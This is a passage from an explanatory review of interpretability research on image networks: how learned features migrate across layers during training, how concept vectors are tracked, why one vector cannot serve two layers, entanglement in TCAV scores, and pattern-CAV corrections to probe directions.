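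### A grid of epochs and layers

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed learned features through a whole training run. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training images), and it reached 72.55% accuracy. For each combination of epoch and layer they examined, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 960 features on the class token.

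To compare features, they recorded each feature's activations on 50,000 test images, which they call its activation profile. For a feature $k$ found at a reference point $A$, they looked for the same feature at another point $B$ with two scores, and kept the larger:

$$r_k = \max\Big(\rho\big(z_k^{A},\, z_k^{B \leftarrow A}\big),\;\; \max_j\, \rho\big(z_k^{A},\, z_j^{B}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation and $z_k^A$ is the feature's profile at $A$. The profile $z_k^{B \leftarrow A}$ comes from running the autoencoder from $A$, unchanged, on the activations at $B$. The profiles $z_j^B$ come from a new autoencoder trained at $B$, and the score uses the best match among them.

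Either score can be low even when the feature is present. The reused autoencoder fails when the feature has rotated or split. It would score 0 in the zebra example, where the old probe failed for the same reason. The fresh autoencoder would score 1 there, but only if it had learned a separate stripe feature. Autoencoders don't reliably learn the same features from run to run, so a low score could be due to chance. Taking the larger score counts the feature as present if either method finds it.

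This makes the measure generous. The fresh score is the best of up to 960 matches, and the best match for a "dog" feature may be a "fur" feature that fires on most of the same pictures. The cut-off is also generous because Järve and colleagues set it at half of the feature's best similarity elsewhere on the grid, so a feature whose best match is only 0.2 still counts as present wherever it scores above 0.1.

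At each epoch, they calculated a feature's centre as a weighted average of the remaining layer numbers, with the weight of layer $\ell$ proportional to $e^{S_\ell}$, where $S_\ell$ is the similarity at that layer. For example, a feature that scores 0.8 at layer 7, 0.6 at layer 8 and below 0.4 elsewhere has its centre at 7.45. A feature's drift is its centre at the end of its active life minus its centre at the start. They counted a feature as migrating if it drifted by more than one layer, and as stable if it drifted by less than half a layer and had at least 70% of its weighted activity within one layer of its main layer.

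### Mostly early, and mostly towards earlier layers

Few features moved towards deeper layers. Their share peaked at 4%, and the few peaks came mostly from early checkpoints. Movement towards earlier layers was more common and also happened mainly in the first part of training. It was strongest among features from early layers and early epochs, which moved an average of about 2.5 layers earlier. Features identified at epoch 1 mostly moved from around layers 3–5 to around layers 1–3.

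Features in the deep layers stabilized first. Those in the early layers became more stable as training went on, but never as stable as the deep ones. A feature did not have to be stable to last, since some from the early layers persisted through much of the training without staying in one place. Features found in the middle and deep layers early in training tended to be short-lived.

A second network, which sorted images into ten broad classes, showed a similar overall pattern. But the movement of features towards earlier layers mostly involved those from later layers, whereas on ImageNet it mostly involved those from early layers. The two datasets differ in both the number of images and how fine the classes are, so this comparison can't show which difference matters.

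The migration counts are low partly because of how migration is defined. A feature that is equally detectable in four or more of the 12 layers counts as "spread" and can't count as migrating. If a feature began in layer 8 and gradually became equally detectable in layers 4 to 8, it could drop out of the count even though it had spread to earlier layers. The evidence also comes from one training run per dataset, on a small network trained with labels. The researchers stopped training the autoencoders after 150 epochs instead of waiting for them to converge.

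The kinds of features also changed during training. Järve and colleagues called a feature class-specific if no other class activated it even half as strongly as its top class did. Among the features they selected, 8% were class-specific at epoch 1, 27% at epoch 100 and 33% at epoch 300. Explanations in terms of object classes may therefore fit a network better late in training than early. But even at epoch 300, 64% of the features belonged neither to one class nor to a small group of related classes. The researchers found no notable link between a feature's type and whether it migrated.

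All these results come from class tokens, so they don't show which part of the image activates a feature. A "striped" feature in the class token could come from a zebra or from a curtain behind it, and could switch from one to the other during training while staying in the same layer.

The class token contains only what attention has gathered from the patches. When a feature "migrates" from layer 5 to layer 3 during training, the patch tokens may therefore have held the information at layer 3 all along, and the class token may just have started collecting it at an earlier layer. Repeating the analysis on patch tokens, which Järve and colleagues suggest as future work, would help show whether this happened. Relevance propagation from single features, the method that traced the "Despair" feature to pills and a face, could then show whether a feature keeps responding to the same part of the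 image.

### Textures, epoch by epoch

Named concepts can also be followed through training, but training a classifier for each one takes time. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing a vector from the mean activation of all the pictures to the mean activation of the concept pictures. On a ResNet-50, this took an average of 1.1 seconds per vector, against 135.4 seconds for the usual method. The vectors from the two methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 and separated concept pictures from random ones about equally well.

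The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. After every epoch, they tested texture concepts such as "striped" and "polka-dotted" at the end of each of the network's four blocks, with 100 sets of random pictures. This required 400 vectors per concept per epoch, which would take about 15 hours to compute with the usual method and about 7 minutes with the fast one, based on average times.

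The vectors became better at recognising textures during training. Their accuracy and the network's own test accuracy both jumped when the researchers divided the learning rate, the size of each training step, by ten. Textures were easier to detect in the early and middle blocks than in the last one. The ranking of concepts also changed with depth. "Wave" ranked first in the first block, second in the next and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed among the top concepts throughout.

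An analyst who tested for "wave" only in the last block might conclude that the network had barely learned it. But a concept that is easy to detect in the first block need not affect the prediction. The matching jumps in accuracy fit the idea that the network uses textures, but smaller training steps may also make all of its activations less noisy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues computed new vectors after every epoch, so in the zebra example their method would keep detecting stripes even if the stripe vector rotated by 90 degrees. Steady accuracy therefore shows that the concept can still be detected, but not that a vector from an earlier epoch would still work.

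### Units that change their subject

Conversely, a unit can keep its place in the network while its meaning changes. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP with sparse output, in which each entry serves as a learned feature without a separate autoencoder. They widened the output to 55,296 entries and set negative values to zero. In the sparser of their two models, only 0.47% of the entries were active on average. Most entries respond to both images and words, so the researchers could name an entry by running 98,619 words through the network and seeing which ones activated it most.

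They did this at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. One entry responded first to beards and goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another entry became the Gosling feature at about the time the first switched to Beckham. A feature for football players narrowed to Lionel Messi. Another responded first to eye make-up and finally to the word "conjunctivitis", although some pictures of eye make-up still activated it, so the network may have trouble telling the two apart.

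An analyst who labelled the first entry "Gosling" midway through training and kept the label would have misread the finished network, because the Gosling feature had moved to a different entry. Matching features by what activates them, as Järve and colleagues did, could have linked the feature to its new entry.

The examples show that such changes happen but not how often, because the researchers picked them for illustration. They also don't show whether new knowledge or random drift causes the changes. The features describe the whole image, so a change from "goatee" to "Beckham" doesn't show whether the evidence moved from the chin to the rest of the face.

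### Why one vector can't serve two layers

The same concept can also look different in two layers of a finished network. *Explaining Explainability* gives a mathematical reason. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of one layer into those of a later layer. Vectors $u$ in the earlier layer and $v$ in the later one are consistent if adding either has the same effect for every input:

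$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v \quad \text{for all } a .$$

Since $v$ is a fixed vector, $f(a+u) - f(a)$ cannot depend on $a$. Differentiating gives $f'(a+u) = f'(a)$, so the slope of $f$ repeats with period $u$. $f$ must therefore be the sum of a linear function and a function with period $u$.

Even a single rectifier breaks the condition. With a step of $u = 1$, the output rises from 2 to 3 if $a$ starts at 2, rises from 0 to 0.5 if $a$ starts at −0.5, and stays at 0 if $a$ starts at −3. The changes are 1, 0.5 and 0, so no single $v$ can equal all three.

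The argument covers all possible activations, but real images may produce only some of them. The condition would hold if every image kept the rectifier switched on, because the step would then always have the same effect. It also holds if the layers in between pass the direction along unchanged, whatever they do to other directions. Consistency therefore needs special circumstances, and experiments are needed to find out whether networks meet them. The researchers tested vectors for "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and found a mismatch between layers. The mismatch was smaller than for random directions but remained even after they optimised the later vector to reduce it.

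To see what this does to explanations, they needed a network whose correct explanation they knew. They built Elements, a set of artificial images that each show four objects with a random colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", with a class for every allowed combination, so an accurate network has to use all three properties. A small convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy.

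TCAV, which counts how often a concept raises a class score, gave contradictory results across the layers of this network. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. In a ResNet-50, "striped" raised the scores for tiger and leopard in a late layer, while results from the earlier layers suggested no effect.

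The researchers measured agreement as $|2(p - 0.5)|$, where $p$ is the share of layers in which a concept appears to have a positive influence. If that is true of three out of four layers, the agreement score is 0.5. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on the ResNet-50, so layers usually agreed. But 23% of the agreement scores on Elements and 14% on the ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since Schnoor and colleagues describe the concept scores of nearly neutral concepts as unstable. The researchers counted only statistically significant concept scores, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

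### Red triangles and stripes on the left

Elements also made it possible to study entanglement, where a vector for one concept also represents another. The researchers made three versions of the images. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles, and only triangles, were red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

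Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point in opposing directions, so a vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green". A high score for "red" could therefore come partly from the absence of blue.

For the class "striped triangles", TCAV correctly gave high scores only to "striped" and "triangle" in the first version. In the second version, "red" also scored high. The researchers consider this misleading, because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly and so probably did not use colour. But in the second version a red object is always a triangle, so the network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle and still make no mistakes. Testing it on a striped red square, which it had never seen in training, would settle the question.

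A concept vector can also depend on position. In a convolutional layer, it has a set of weights for each grid cell, and the length of that set shows how much the cell counts. When the example pictures had stripes only on the left, the weights on the right were close to zero. The researchers used this to test a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". The vector for stripes on the left got a high TCAV score for that class, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the scores of random vectors. Such vectors can reveal that a network treats the two sides differently, but they can also mislead an analyst whose example pictures happen to show the concept in only one place.

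On skin lesions, the results depended on the choice of contrast pictures. Probes for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the contrast pictures were random photographs, and 60% to 75% accurate when they were lesions that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. But with the labelled lesions, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared the same contrast pictures. The researchers decided that they couldn't interpret the TCAV scores for these concepts, even though many of the scores agreed across layers. Agreement between layers is therefore not enough to show that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

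### Probes that point off the concept

Even with well-chosen pictures, a probe's weights can point in the wrong direction, because training rewards them for sorting the pictures and not for finding the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show why. Suppose stripes add 1 to the first activation and nothing to the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). Something unrelated, such as lighting, also pushes the activations up and down along the direction $(\sin\alpha, \cos\alpha)$. A good classifier uses the second activation to cancel the lighting. If each activation also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the least noisy weights are $(1, w_2)$ with

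$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\alpha}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\alpha} .$$

For $\alpha$ = 45° and $\sigma^2$ = 0.1, $w_2$ is −0.5/0.6, or about −0.83, so the probe points about 40 degrees away from the true direction. If a class's score has the gradient (0, −1), it doesn't depend on stripes. But its sensitivity along the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is 0.64, which TCAV counts as a positive influence.

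Their fix, called a pattern-CAV, subtracts the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. Lighting that varies the same way in both groups cancels out, leaving (1, 0). Visual-TCAV and ConEx build their concept vectors in a similar way.

To check the repair, Pahde and colleagues compared activations for the same picture with and without a planted concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The difference gave them the true direction. The difference of averages came closer to that direction than the probe did in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three sets of images. The probe was better at sorting pictures, so it remains the better choice for detecting a concept.

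The repair also helped change what a network relies on. The researchers trained networks that used the timestamp as a shortcut, then continued training with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector. When every test picture had a timestamp, the VGG16 was right 28% of the time before this correction, 30% to 37% after a correction with probe directions and 69% after one with the difference of averages. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82% to 80%. The choice of direction mattered much less on a vision transformer, which was right 67% of the time before the correction, 72% with the best probe and 73% with the difference of averages.

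The repair removes only influences unrelated to the concept. If most of the striped pictures also show grass, the difference of averages points partly towards grass. No formula could separate red from triangle using the Elements images in which the two always occur together. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work. The vectors that Schmalwasser and colleagues used to track textures have the same weakness, because subtracting the average of all pictures gives the same direction as subtracting the average of pictures without the concept.
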